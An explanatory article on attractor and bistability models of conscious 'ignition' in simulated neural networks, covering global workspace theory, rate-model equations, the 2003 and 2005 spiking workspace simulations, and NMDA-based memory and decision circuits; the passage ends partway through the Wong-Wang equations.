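# Attractor and bistability models of ignition in simulated neural networks

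## Ignition, recurrent excitation and bistability

Ignition is a sudden, widespread rise in the activity of a brain or a simulated network that a stimulus either triggers fully or fails to trigger. Neuroscientists use the word mostly for what happens around the moment when a person becomes aware of a weak or very brief stimulus. A common way to study it is masking, in which an experimenter flashes a digit for 16 milliseconds and then shows a second pattern, the mask. If the mask comes soon enough, the viewer reports no digit. Dehaene's lecture *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience* (2026) describes scalp recordings made with delays of 16 to 100 milliseconds between digit and mask. The early responses grew roughly in proportion to the delay. A later wave, peaking near 370 milliseconds, stayed small at short delays and then rose steeply, and its size tracked the fraction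 of digits that viewers reported seeing.

*Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments on sight, hearing and touch in which neural activity on perceived and missed trials diverges abruptly, some 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus begins. On perceived trials, a surge of extra activity then spreads, particularly toward the prefrontal and parietal cortex.

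Global neuronal workspace (GNW) theory offers an explanation of why that surge matters. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processors at once. Ten years later, Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues proposed which neurons do the broadcasting. In their version, the processors, which recognise shapes or prepare movements, work in parallel without awareness. The workspace neurons are at a higher level. Their long axons run to and from distant parts of the brain, and they are densest in prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. A content becomes conscious when these neurons amplify it and make it available across the brain. During ignition, only the neurons that code for the current content fire, and inhibition silences the rest. Dehaene remarks that if all the workspace neurons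 fired together, the result would be epilepsy.

The argument linking ignition to conscious access starts from the fact that people can name, remember and plan around a stimulus they have noticed. A masked word can still speed up a later response, but Dehaene and Changeux (2011), in *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing*, report that such effects weaken at deeper stages of processing and typically vanish within half a second. Information that many processors can use must therefore reach all of them and last. A single wave of activity travelling up from the senses is too brief, but a self-sustaining state spread over long-distance neurons would meet both requirements. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, also postulate that this global availability "is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state". Recordings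 can show that ignition accompanies reports of seeing, and simulations can show how ignition might arise, but neither explains why availability should feel like anything. Mashour and colleagues accordingly confine themselves to access, meaning the availability of information for report, memory and action.

Even the link between ignition and conscious access is disputed. Some researchers locate visual awareness in an earlier, negative wave that peaks about 260 milliseconds after the stimulus. When people saw shapes that were irrelevant to their task, the earlier wave remained and the late wave disappeared, which suggests the late wave has more to do with reporting than with seeing. Mashour and colleagues reply that it is hard to be sure people saw shapes they were not attending to, and they call the controversy unresolved.

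According to *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, visual information becomes conscious only if neurons in visual cortex represent it explicitly, if that representation is long and intense enough to reach a parietal and prefrontal network, and if the whole assembly then ignites into a self-sustained state. The third condition concerns the network's dynamics, which can't be determined from a wiring diagram alone. A simulation can show whether the network's loops amplify a signal gently, let it run away, or have little effect. It also allows experiments that can't be done on people. When Dehaene and Changeux (2005) disabled the top-down connections in their simulated cortex in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, ignition no longer occurred. A successful simulation shows that its mechanisms are sufficient for ignition, but other mechanisms might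 be sufficient too.

The ingredient that most such models share is recurrent excitation: excitation that returns, directly or through other neurons, to the neurons that produced it.

### A population that excites itself

The smallest network with such a loop is one population of neurons. Let r stand for its average firing, scaled so that 0 is silence and 1 the maximum. Let I stand for input from outside, and w for the strength with which the population's own firing comes back to it. A rate model, which tracks the average firing of a population and not individual spikes, needs only one equation:

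dr/dt = −r + 1/(1 + exp(−10(wr + I − 0.5)))

Time is measured in units of the population's time constant, the time in which undriven activity falls to about 37 percent of its starting value. The term −r represents that decay. The fraction is an S-shaped function of the total drive, wr + I. It is close to 0 when the drive is well below 0.5, exactly one half at 0.5, and close to 1 when the drive is well above 0.5. *Neural Rate Models*, a tutorial for neuroscience students by Gu, Li and colleagues, works through nearly the same equation with other constants.

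A fixed point is a state that the network's update rule leaves unchanged, which here is a value of r at which drive and decay cancel. With w = 0.3 there is exactly one fixed point for any input, and activity moves toward it from any starting value. As I increases, the fixed point rises continuously, passing r = 0.1 at an input of about 0.25 and r = 0.9 at about 0.45. Without feedback, the same rise would take an input range of 0.28 to 0.72. Feedback therefore makes the response steeper, but activity can still settle at any intermediate level, depending on the input.

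Bistability, meaning two attractors under the same input, requires feedback to grow faster than decay over some range of r. The S-curve is steepest in its middle, where its slope is 10/4 = 2.5. When r rises slightly, feedback therefore grows by at most 2.5w times the increase, while decay grows by the full increase. If 2.5w is below 1, decay always grows faster and there can be only one fixed point, so bistability needs w above 0.4.

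With w = 1 and I = 0, the network has three fixed points, at r of about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. If activity starts at 0.6, the S-curve gives 0.73, which is more than the 0.6 lost to decay, so activity rises. If it starts at 0.4, the curve gives 0.27 and activity falls. The outer two points are attractors, states to which the network returns after small disturbances. The middle one is unstable because any small disturbance grows. It is the threshold between two basins of attraction, the sets of starting states from which the network settles into each attractor. Activity that starts below 0.5 settles into the low state, and activity that starts above 0.5 settles into the high one.

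This network ignites if an input pulse raises r above 0.5. With an input of I = 0.5, activity that starts in the low state takes about 0.81 time constants to reach this threshold, or about 80 milliseconds if the time constant is 100 milliseconds. A pulse lasting 0.7 time constants raises r to only about 0.44, and r then falls back. A pulse lasting 0.9 raises r to about 0.54, and r then rises to 0.993 without further input. Halving the input to 0.25 lengthens the required pulse to about three time constants. Even with unlimited input, the pulse must last about 0.7 time constants, because r cannot rise faster than its time constant allows.

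A weak input never ignites the network, however long it lasts, because the low state disappears only when the input is strong enough. This disappearance is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of a network's attractors as an input or parameter changes. A steady positive input raises the low state and lowers the threshold, from 0.5 with no input to about 0.33 at I = 0.1. At I of about 0.18 the two meet near r = 0.11 and vanish, leaving only the high state. When I is negative (external inhibition), the high state and the threshold meet at I of about −0.18, and the network must switch off. Between −0.18 and 0.18 both stable states exist, and the network's history determines which one it occupies.

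In *Neural Dynamics*, a 2016 textbook chapter, Schöner, Reimann and Lins derive the same sequence from a slightly different equation and explain why it matters for perception. With a single threshold, noisy input near that threshold would make the detection decision flip back and forth. With separate thresholds for switching on and off, a small dip in input after the switch doesn't reverse the decision.

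A single population is a highly simplified model of ignition, with no widespread activity and no competing contents. Its high state also lasts forever, whereas the ignited state in GNW theory is metastable, meaning that it holds for a while and then ends without an outside cause. Dehaene puts the minimum duration of the ignited state at roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds.

### Four marks of all-or-none behaviour

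Experimenters cannot observe attractors directly in a brain, and for most large simulations nobody can specify them explicitly either. Researchers have to infer them from observable signs, four of which are common.

A steep average curve means that the mean response rises sharply over a narrow range of input strength. It is the easiest mark to obtain and the weakest. With w set to 0.39, just short of bistability, r rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the input goes from 0.24 to 0.37, with only one stable state throughout. On a plot of averages, this would be hard to tell from a switch. Averages can also make abrupt changes look gradual. Dehaene discusses recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that reported a stimulus when there was none. The averaged activity before these false alarms appeared to ramp up gradually, which he attributes to abrupt ignitions that began at a different moment on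 each trial.

A better sign is a two-peaked distribution of responses, in which single trials with the same input end either high or low and rarely in between. The one-population network produces this pattern when its starting point varies slightly from trial to trial. The pulse that failed above, I = 0.5 for 0.7 time constants, ignites the network if it starts at r = 0.1 instead of 0.007, because it then needs only about 0.65 time constants to reach the threshold. Near the threshold, small fluctuations before the stimulus therefore decide the outcome, and trials with identical stimuli fall into two groups.

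Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, looked for this sorting in people. They recorded the brain waves of twenty participants who listened for vowels in continuous noise. As the researchers point out, a smooth nonlinear response and a bifurcation predict similar average curves, but only a bifurcation predicts a peak in trial-to-trial variability at the threshold, where high and low trials mix. Every participant's audibility ratings showed that peak, with one cluster of ratings near zero and another above 50 percent. In the brain recordings, the peak appeared only after about 250 to 300 milliseconds. A formal model comparison favoured the smooth response before 250 milliseconds and the bifurcation for most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds.

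When participants heard the sounds without a task, the late positive wave disappeared, which fits the suspicion that it has to do with reporting. The burst of variability remained. This is good evidence for two kinds of trial but weaker evidence for two attractors, because a network with only one attractor can also produce two groups of outcomes if its input varies from trial to trial. In the earlier example with w = 0.39, with the input varying between trials around the steepest point with a standard deviation of 0.1, as it might if attention wandered, about five trials in six settle below 0.2 or above 0.8.

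A two-peaked distribution doesn't mean that failed trials show no activity. Dehaene concludes from decoding experiments on magnetic recordings of the brain that the all-or-none separation holds "only in first approximation", since an unseen stimulus may pass through virtually all the same processing steps with smaller amplitude and for a shorter time. This is compatible with bistability, since the 0.7 pulse drove r to 0.44, nearly half its maximum, before activity died away.

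Persistence, the third mark, means that the high state outlasts the input that caused it. It comes in degrees, and a bistable network does not always show it. At w = 0.6 the equation has two stable states for inputs between about 0.16 and 0.24, but only the low one at zero input, so activity collapses when the stimulus ends. The high state survives complete removal of the input only if w is about 0.79 or more. Conversely, activity can linger without a second attractor. A network with w = 0.39 and a steady background input of 0.305 has one stable state, at r = 0.5, yet after a strong pulse its activity takes about twenty time constants to fall from 0.9 to 0.6. In the magnetic recordings, the late activity patterns lasted about 447 milliseconds on seen trials and 288 on unseen ones, but this difference in duration does not by itself prove a switch between stable states.

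Hysteresis means that the network switches on at a higher input than the one at which it switches off. To test for it, researchers slowly raise the input and then lower it. Schöner and colleagues cite an experiment in which observers watched a display that appears to move when its contrast is high enough. As the contrast rose, they began to see motion at a higher value than the one at which they stopped seeing it as the contrast fell. Psychologists had long attributed such effects to slow processing or response inertia, which is a plausible explanation because any sluggish system lags behind a changing input. Later studies that excluded or minimised these factors still found a perceptual component.

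The same equation shows how the marks come apart as the feedback grows stronger.

| w | Steep average curve | Two-peaked trials at identical input | Persistence at zero input | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Moderate: r goes from 0.1 to 0.9 between I = 0.25 and 0.45 | No | No | No |
| 0.39 | Yes: between 0.24 and 0.37 | No | No | No |
| 0.6 | Yes: a jump at 0.24 | Yes, near the threshold | No | On at 0.24, off at 0.16 |
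| 1 | Yes: a jump at 0.18 | Yes, near the threshold | Yes | On at 0.18, off at −0.18 |

Hysteresis is the hardest of the four signs of bistability to produce in a network that is not bistable. With fluctuating or background input, the network at w = 0.39 can show the other three. But if the input rises and falls slowly enough for activity to keep up, a network with a single stable state per input must follow exactly the same path in both directions. Hysteresis is also the only one of the four that a brief flash, the usual stimulus in ignition experiments, cannot reveal.

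## The spiking workspace simulations of 2003 and 2005

Two simulations from Paris extend the self-exciting loop to a hierarchy of brain areas, adding rival contents and a high-activity state that ends by itself. Stanislas Dehaene, Claire Sergent and Jean-Pierre Changeux published the first in 2003 to explain why people who have just noticed one target often miss the next. Sergent's doctoral thesis, *Dynamique de l'accès à la conscience* (2005), reprints that paper with the accompanying experiments on people. In the second simulation, Dehaene and Changeux used nearly the same network to study how background activity helps or hinders a stimulus.

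### Neurons, columns and areas

Both simulations model individual spiking neurons. Each neuron's voltage drifts toward a resting value of −67 millivolts with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, while currents from other neurons push it up or down. When the voltage reaches −48 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage drops to −80 millivolts for 4 milliseconds, and the spike reaches its target neurons after a short delay. Sodium and potassium currents can make the voltage oscillate 30 to 45 times a second without any stimulus. Excitatory cortical neurons also have an adaptation current, which grows with every spike and makes the next one harder to trigger. A steady activating current represents the brainstem systems that keep the cortex awake, and its strength sets the network's level of vigilance.

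Each column in the model contains 120 neurons, 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory. It represents a simplified vertical slice of cortex and its share of the thalamus, through which most sensory signals reach the cortex. Within each column, excitation runs from the thalamus to the middle layer of the cortex, then to the upper and lower layers, and back to the thalamus. This loop takes about 25 milliseconds.

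Four areas, A to D, form a hierarchy. A receives the stimulus, B continues the sensory processing, and C and D represent association cortex in the temporal, parietal, frontal and cingulate regions. Each area has one column for the first target and one for the second, which makes eight columns and 960 neurons in all.

Feedforward connections run from each area to the next and act on AMPA receptors, which respond to the brain's main excitatory transmitter with a current that fades within a few milliseconds. Top-down connections run from each area to all the areas below it and act on NMDA receptors, which respond to the same transmitter with a current that decays over about 40 milliseconds in this model. Top-down signals also take longer to arrive, from 8 milliseconds between neighbouring areas to 14 from D to A. Top-down connections between columns for the same target are twice as strong as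 the diffuse ones that reach every column below.

NMDA receptors respond weakly unless the receiving neuron is already excited. In the model, the receptors reach about 5 percent of their full conductance at the resting voltage and about 15 percent at the firing threshold. Top-down input therefore has little effect on a silent neuron but amplifies the activity of one that the stimulus is already driving.

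The rivalry comes from inhibitory neurons in C and D, which also contact the column for the other target, with connections five times as strong as those inside their own column. The 2003 network has no such rivalry in A and B, because the attentional blink can occur even between a sound and a picture, which the brain processes separately at first.

### How the first target blocks the second

In an attentional blink experiment, people look for two targets in a rapid stream of items. They usually report the first but often miss the second if it appears 100 to 500 milliseconds later. To simulate this, the modellers stimulated the thalamic neurons for the first target for 40 milliseconds, then gave the neurons for the second a similar pulse after a gap of up to 400 milliseconds.

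The first target triggered a short burst of firing that traveled up the hierarchy. About 80 milliseconds later, top-down signals caused sustained firing in its neurons, and inhibition in C and D pushed the second target's neurons away from their firing threshold. When the second target arrived 250 milliseconds after the first, the sustained firing had decayed, and the second target also ignited the network. When the gap was 150 milliseconds, the second target excited only A and B.

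In recordings of human brain activity during the blink, the waves that accompany visual processing and word meaning likewise remain, while a later wave called the P300 drops sharply. The modellers matched the preserved waves to the firing in A and B, and the P300 to the firing in C and D. The timing fits less well, because in the experiment by Dehaene and his colleagues the blink was strongest at a gap of about 260 milliseconds, by which time the simulated network had already recovered. They attribute the mismatch partly to their use of signal delays from monkey visual areas, which should be shorter than the delays between distant areas of a human brain.

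To test whether long-distance feedback matters, the modellers repeated the simulation at a gap of 100 milliseconds with the top-down connections removed, weakened by half, or limited to neighbouring areas. Each time, activity from the second target reached C and D, and the blink disappeared. This shows that the blocking depends on long-distance feedback, but not that reporting a target does. The modellers counted a target as reportable if its neurons fired in C or D, and a brief pulse travelling up the hierarchy meets that criterion. A network with no feedback would therefore appear to report both targets without igniting for either.

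In the simulation, at a fixed gap between the targets, the second target's neurons in D fired strongly on some trials and hardly at all on others, so the gradual dip in average performance could come from mixing two kinds of trial. To check this in people, the researchers showed ten students streams of letter strings, each lasting 43 milliseconds and followed by a 43-millisecond blank. The first target was XOOX or OXXO, and the second was a French number word. The students rated how well they had seen the word by moving a cursor on a continuous scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility". At the gap where performance was worst, they rated about half the words as highly as clearly seen ones and the other half as though no word had appeared, and almost never chose a position in between.

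The 2003 paper presents this result as the confirmation of a prediction. Sergent instead introduces the simulation as a possible mechanism for a jump the experiments had already revealed. The match is still informative, but it is weaker evidence than if it had been predicted before anyone had seen the data.

*Good vibrations, bad vibrations*, a review of brain rhythms in the attentional blink, describes another explanation of the blink. Fell and colleagues proposed that processing the first target suppresses a burst of fast oscillation that the brain needs in order to select the second target, about 100 milliseconds after that target appears. This would place the failure early in sensory processing, whereas in the workspace simulation the early response survives and the later amplification fails.

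### Masking: argued, not simulated

Real attentional blink experiments need a mask after the second target, but the simulation has none. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux argue that a mask cuts the target's activity down to a brief pulse. They could give the network such a pulse directly, so they concluded that "no masking was necessary". The 2005 simulation supports a simple account of masking by itself, in which activity from too short a pulse climbs the hierarchy and dies out before feedback can sustain it.

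Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache (2011), in *The Global Neuronal Workspace Model of Conscious Access*, count masking, as a form of stimulus degradation, among the conditions that the simulations capture. However, the simulations contain only a short or weak stimulus. A real mask is a second stimulus with its own neurons, and it could compete with the target in C and D or ignite the network itself. Sergent cites evidence that the mask can also act at higher stages of processing and proposes that a later model include it explicitly.

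Recordings from electrodes in the brains of ten patients fit the idea of a short-lived wave. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, masked words produced activity in several cortical areas, mostly within the first 300 milliseconds, but no coherent activity between distant areas. The same pattern would appear if the mask interrupted the signals returning from higher areas instead of shortening the signal on its way up. *Illuminating consciousness*, a recent review, emphasizes those returning signals, citing masking studies that indicate sensory information must travel back to visual cortex from higher areas before a person can report it.

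The students' ratings pose a harder problem. In a control experiment, the researchers showed them a single masked word for 14 to 86 milliseconds. The ratings formed one peak, which moved smoothly toward higher visibility as the duration increased. If masking worked by shortening a pulse below a fixed critical duration, trials near that duration should have split into seen and unseen.

A further experiment combined both manipulations. When the word lasted 57 milliseconds and followed the first target by 258 milliseconds, the ratings had two peaks, with 15.1 percent of them at zero and another cluster around a rating of 65 percent. Showing the word for longer moved the upper cluster gradually, while the blink added trials at zero. Sergent and Dehaene suggest that a longer display lets people pick up a few features, then letters and finally the whole word, so several small jumps could look like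 a smooth increase. They also point to an apparent jump in the ratings between word durations of 29 and 43 milliseconds. Sergent's thesis mentions a later masking study by Del Cul, Dehaene and Leboyer that found a discontinuity on the same kind of scale. The case for a single ignition threshold is therefore stronger for the blink than for masking.

### A critical duration that depends on vigilance

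In 2005, Dehaene and Changeux began by stimulating one column on its own. Its firing stayed high only while the stimulus lasted, so the column's internal loop was too weak to sustain the activity.

With the four areas connected, a very short stimulus still produced only a short pulse. Once the stimulus exceeded a critical duration, however, the higher areas sent back enough excitation to keep the lower ones firing, and the lower areas in turn kept driving the higher ones. Firing in area A then had two peaks. The first followed the stimulus, and the second, driven by the higher areas, lasted far longer than the stimulus. Without the top-down connections, only the first peak remained. Weakening these connections or making them sparser lengthened the critical duration, and past a certain point no stimulus could ignite the network.

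The critical duration also depends on the activating current. In the model's equation for a neuron's voltage, a more negative value of this current means stronger excitation and so higher vigilance.

| Activating current (µA/cm²) | Activity without a stimulus | Stimulus needed for ignition |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than −0.6 | None | None is sufficient, however long or intense |
| −0.6 | No spikes or fast oscillations | More than 30 ms |
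| −0.8 | Fast oscillations begin around this level | 15 ms |
| −1.0 | Low firing rates; spontaneous ignition rare | As little as 5 ms |

The current brings neurons closer to their firing threshold and increases their response to the same stimulus. In a single column these effects add up smoothly, but with feedback between areas, the same small gain can determine whether the network ignites. A steady background input has the same role in the one-population equation.

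Waking up and noticing a stimulus are different kinds of transition in this model. As vigilance rises, fast oscillations appear suddenly at a definite frequency, but their amplitude grows continuously from zero (a Hopf bifurcation). At ignition, firing rates jump. Dehaene and Changeux use this difference to explain how wakefulness can come in degrees while access to a particular stimulus does not.

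Their account also implies that damage to long-distance connections should raise the threshold for seeing without preventing early processing. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) describe evidence from patients in the first clinical stage of multiple sclerosis, which damages the brain's long-distance fibres. These patients needed a longer delay between target and mask to see the target, and the size of this deficit correlated with the fibre damage. The unconscious influence of masked stimuli on their responses remained intact. This fits the model well, although fibre damage could also raise the threshold by slowing or weakening ascending signals.

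### One stimulus, two outcomes

To see how much the result varied near the threshold, Dehaene and Changeux presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times at an activating current of −0.9. On most trials, the first wave of firing reached even area D. The later response, measured in area A from 75 to 225 milliseconds after the stimulus, had a two-peaked distribution, with a weak or absent response on some trials and an intense, prolonged one on others. The average voltages in the two groups of trials were almost identical until about 110 milliseconds after the stimulus, when they separated sharply.

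This version of the simulation is deterministic once a run begins, so whether the network ignites depends entirely on the voltages and recent firing of its neurons when the stimulus arrives. Dehaene and Changeux looked for a simpler predictor that an experimenter could measure from outside, such as the average firing rate or the size of the ongoing oscillations. Only the phase of the oscillations in area A helped predict ignition, which was more likely when the stimulus reached the cortex while its neurons were already partly excited. The statistical support is weak, because phase was one of four candidate measures and its p-value was just under 0.045.

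The simulated responses resemble recordings from monkeys. In visual areas, neurons fire an early burst whether or not the animal reports the stimulus, but sustained firing follows only when the animal reports it. Some experiments have found slightly stronger early activity on seen trials, which could suggest that awareness begins earlier than the workspace theory allows. The 2003 simulation produced a small difference of this kind in area B. It arose because seen trials were more likely to have started under favourable conditions, so it need not mean that the early activity is part of awareness.

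### Why the ignited state ends

Ignition in the 2005 network lasts 200 to 300 milliseconds, and then the adaptation current ends it without any outside signal. Each spike adds 0.01 millisiemens per square centimetre to the adaptation conductance, which decays with a time constant of 200 milliseconds. At 50 spikes a second, the conductance therefore builds up toward 0.01 × 50 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is as large as the leak conductance that normally pulls the neuron back to rest. Eventually the adaptation current outweighs the excitation from the rest of the network, and the firing collapses.

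The one-population equation shows why the end is abrupt. With w = 1, the high state vanishes when inhibition reaches about −0.18. If adaptation acts as inhibition and builds up toward −0.3 with a time constant of 200 milliseconds, it passes −0.18 after about 183 milliseconds. Activity stays high until then, declining only slightly, and soon afterwards falls to the low state.

When Dehaene and Changeux set the adaptation conductance to zero, ignited activity lasted "essentially ad infinitum". This is the most direct evidence of bistability in either paper, because the same network under the same conditions could then either stay quiet or remain active long after the stimulus ended. With adaptation restored, the high state becomes metastable, because the firing that maintains it also slowly builds up the adaptation that weakens it. Some other models produce temporary states without relying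 on adaptation to weaken an attractor.

Adaptation also gives the ignited state a nearly fixed length when the stimulus is short. Stimuli shorter than about 230 milliseconds all produced about 230 milliseconds of activity. With longer stimuli, activity lasted as long as the stimulus, because the neurons had already adapted and could not sustain their firing after it ended. Dehaene and Changeux compare this with data Efron published in 1970, in which observers judged all flashes below a critical duration to last about 130 milliseconds and judged longer ones accurately. Only the shape of the curve is similar. They say the model's duration of 200 to 300 milliseconds depends on their choice of parameters, and that local processes in the visual system might explain Efron's result instead.

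Adaptation probably does not fully explain how one conscious content gives way to the next. Sergent cites studies of patients with brain damage suggesting that the attentional blink may end partly because the brain redirects attention to the second target, which involves the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. Dehaene and colleagues describe other networks in which a negative reward signal destabilises the current state when that state does not serve the goal. In those simulations, how long a state lasts depends on how useful it is, which seems closer to what someone working on a problem needs than a fixed duration.

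### Ignition without a stimulus

The network sometimes ignited when nothing had stimulated it. The neurons for one of the two contents became active together in all four areas for 200 to 300 milliseconds, at rates approaching 50 to 100 spikes a second, while inhibition silenced the neurons for the other content in C and D. These episodes almost always began in area D and spread downward, the reverse of the order a stimulus produces. They were rare at the vigilance levels in the table and became common when the activating current was stronger than −1.0. Beyond −1.2, one followed another continuously. When the network had more than two contents, they became active in random order. Dehaene and Changeux compare this to the stream of consciousness William James described.

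To see how such an episode affects a stimulus, Dehaene and Changeux located an isolated spontaneous ignition of the first content at a current of −1.0. Because the simulation was deterministic, they could rerun it from the same starting state, adding a stimulus for the second content at various moments. If the stimulus arrived during the spontaneous episode, the activity it evoked rose through A and B, and occasionally reached C and D, but never became self-sustaining. If it came earlier or later, it ignited the network normally. A stimulus just before the expected episode prevented the episode, so the blocking works in both directions.

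They propose this as a mechanism for inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to notice something conspicuous. The model also implies that spontaneous trains of thought could have the same effect. Higher vigilance would then let a shorter stimulus ignite the network, but the network would more often be occupied already.

Duration weakens the comparison with inattentional blindness. In the experiments, the unnoticed object may stay in view for a long time, whereas one spontaneous ignition lasts less than a third of a second. Blocking the object throughout would require a nearly unbroken series of ignitions. The network produces such a series at high vigilance, but the blocking simulation used a single isolated episode. People in the experiments also follow instructions about what to attend to, while the simulation has no task that could keep one set of contents in control,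 so whatever happens to be active does the blocking.

### What the modellers built in

Some of these results follow almost directly from the wiring. Strong mutual inhibition in C and D makes it very hard for two contents to be active there at once, so the network's inability to ignite for both targets is close to a design choice. The duration of ignition similarly reflects the strength and time constant of the adaptation current. The modellers took membrane and receptor properties unchanged from earlier publications and based the layout of the top-down connections on anatomy. They give no comparable justification for the strength of those connections, although the network stops igniting when it is too low.

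The model also simplifies by assigning AMPA receptors to feedforward connections and NMDA receptors to feedback connections, whereas real excitatory synapses contain both in varying proportions. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) acknowledge that this is open to criticism and defend the assumption with recordings in which drugs that block NMDA receptors left early sensory responses intact but impaired later ones. These results support a role for slow receptors in the late phase of processing, but they don't show that the connections are as neatly separated as in the model.

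The modellers also left out most of the workspace. Area D stands for the top of a hierarchy that should connect to systems for memory, speech and action, but they included none of those systems. Dehaene and colleagues state that they assumed the winning content would reach other regions but did not simulate this. Dehaene and Changeux point out that a single column per content cannot capture the increasingly abstract processing of real cortical areas. Later models wired from anatomical data cover far more of the cortex.

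In *The Neuronal Workspace Model*, Changeux and Dehaene (2008) explain that they had to choose between physiological detail and the ability to perform tasks. Their simulations with spiking neurons and layered columns reproduce firing patterns but perform no task. Their other, simpler networks perform tasks such as sorting cards by a hidden rule, but they use units that represent clusters of neurons and omit the layers and the thalamus. Changeux and Dehaene had not found a way to simulate such tasks with detailed neurons. The 2003 and 2005 networks can therefore show how activity might become available to other systems, but they don't include any systems that use it.

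Other results were less predictable from the design. No parameter specifies the critical duration, the two-peaked distribution of responses to identical stimuli or the tendency of spontaneous episodes to begin at the top. All three arose from the interaction of many neurons, and the critical duration shifted consistently when vigilance changed. Dehaene and Changeux also tried different sources of background activity (neurons that oscillate on their own, neurons with randomly fluctuating thresholds, and a mixture of the two) and found few differences in the results. The two simulations show a steep threshold, two-peaked responses and activity that outlasts the stimulus, but neither paper tests for hysteresis. A test that slowly raised and lowered the input would be hard to interpret, because adaptation would build up during the test and shift the point at which the network switches off.

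## The NMDA decision circuit and its two stable states

In the 2005 workspace simulation, only loops between areas could keep a column active after its stimulus ended. Another family of models puts a self-sustaining loop inside one patch of cortex. Xiao-Jing Wang, Nicolas Brunel and Kong-Fatt Wong built these models to explain how monkeys hold a picture in mind for several seconds and how they judge the direction of moving dots. The models do not cover consciousness, but many later ignition models use the same circuit for each cortical area. Its equations are simple enough that its stable states can be calculated instead of inferred from simulated recordings.

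### A memory held by one group of neurons

Brunel and Wang (2001), in *Effects of Neuromodulation in a Cortical Network Model of Object Working Memory*, simulated 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, all connected to one another. Each neuron also receives 2,400 random spikes per second from outside the network. The excitatory neurons include five groups of 80, each of which responds to a different picture. Connections within a group are 2.1 times as strong as the baseline, as they might be if learning had strengthened the links between cells that often fired together. Connections between groups are slightly weaker than the baseline. The inhibitory neurons receive excitation from all the excitatory neurons and inhibit all of them in return.

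At rest, the excitatory neurons fire about 3 spikes a second. The outside input alone would make them fire steadily, but the input from the rest of the network is, on balance, inhibitory and keeps them just below the firing threshold. A small increase in input therefore has a large effect. When Brunel and Wang raised the outside input to one group by about 5 percent for half a second, its firing rate rose to about 25 spikes a second. The rate stayed there for the four-second delay that followed, because the group's strong internal connections had made its recurrent input slightly excitatory on balance. The recurrent input to the other groups stayed inhibitory on balance, and they fired a little less than before.

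The resting and memory states coexist only over a limited range of connection strengths. If the connections within a group are too weak, its activity does not persist after the stimulus ends. If they are stronger than about 2.25 times the baseline, the resting state becomes unstable. Inhibition also matters. Strengthening it lowers both firing rates until the memory state disappears, and weakening it raises both until the resting state disappears.

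Global inhibition also allows extra excitation to end a memory. When Brunel and Wang raised the outside input to every neuron by 50% for 400 milliseconds, the added excitation recruited so much inhibition that the active group fell back to rest. In the one-population equation, by contrast, only a negative input could switch the high state off.

### Why the loop needs slow synapses

Wang's *Synaptic Basis of Cortical Persistent Activity* (1999) had already examined why such a loop should depend mainly on NMDA receptors. His simplest example is one neuron that excites itself. With an NMDA current that decays with a time constant of 80 milliseconds, the neuron kept firing after a brief input at 36 spikes a second, or one every 28 milliseconds. About 70 percent of the current is left after 28 milliseconds, enough to trigger the next spike. An AMPA current with a time constant of 2 milliseconds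 falls to less than a millionth of its peak in the same time. The neuron with AMPA synapses stopped firing when the input ended, even though its peak current was about ten times larger.

In a large population, neurons fire at different moments, so even brief currents, such as those through AMPA receptors, could add up to a steady drive. One remaining problem is the firing rate. AMPA currents hardly saturate at realistic rates, and Wang found that a reasonably robust high state with AMPA alone required 100 to 200 spikes a second or more, while prefrontal neurons fire at 10 to 50 during memory delays. NMDA currents do saturate, because many NMDA channels are still open from one spike when the next arrives. Above roughly 50 spikes a second, additional spikes add very little current, which lets the loop settle at a moderate rate. With NMDA alone, the lowest sustained rates stayed below 40 spikes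 a second.

The second problem is stability. Feedback inhibition can bring an AMPA-driven network down to realistic rates, but the excitation then acts faster than the inhibition. Activity overshoots, the late inhibition pushes it too low, and the swings grow until the network falls silent. Wang varied how quickly excitation decayed while keeping the average drive the same. In a network firing at about 33 spikes a second, the high state survived with a decay time of 18 milliseconds but collapsed at 17. When he replaced the inhibition with short-term depression, a temporary weakening of recently active synapses, the high state required a decay time of at least 50 milliseconds.

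The two stable states do not depend on inhibition. Wang's first networks contained only excitatory neurons and could still either rest or fire persistently at about 40 spikes a second. Inhibition becomes essential when two groups must compete.

### Two groups and two equations

Wang (2002), in *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits*, adapted the memory circuit to model decision-making. In the experiment he modelled, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which move together to the left or right while the rest move at random. The coherence is the percentage of dots that move together. The monkey reports the direction with an eye movement, and before the movement, neurons in its parietal cortex gradually increase their firing. Wang's network has 2,000 neurons, including one group of 240 for each direction.

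In 2006, Wong and Wang, in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions*, reduced this network to two variables. They replaced each population with its average activity, held the neurons that prefer neither direction at a constant rate, and treated every process faster than the NMDA receptors as instantaneous. Without the small contribution of recurrent AMPA currents, the result is:

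dS₁/dt = −S₁/τ + γ(1 − S₁)r₁

dS₂/dt = −S₂/τ + γ(1 − S₂)r₂

r₁ = f(J·S₁ − K·S₂ + I₀ + I₁ + noise)

r₂ = f(J·S₂ − K·S₁ + I₀ + I₂ + noise)

f(x) = (ax − b)/(1 − exp(−d(ax − b)))

S₁ and S₂ are the fractions of NMDA channels that each group's spikes keep open, and r₁ and r₂ are the groups' firing rates. The channels close with a time constant τ of 100 milliseconds. The constant γ, 0.641, sets how many of the closed channels each spike opens, and the factor (1 − S) makes S saturate. I₀ is the background current, and I₁ and I₂ are the currents from the stimulus. The function f converts the total current x into a firing rate, where a sets its gain, b its threshold and d the sharpness of its bend.

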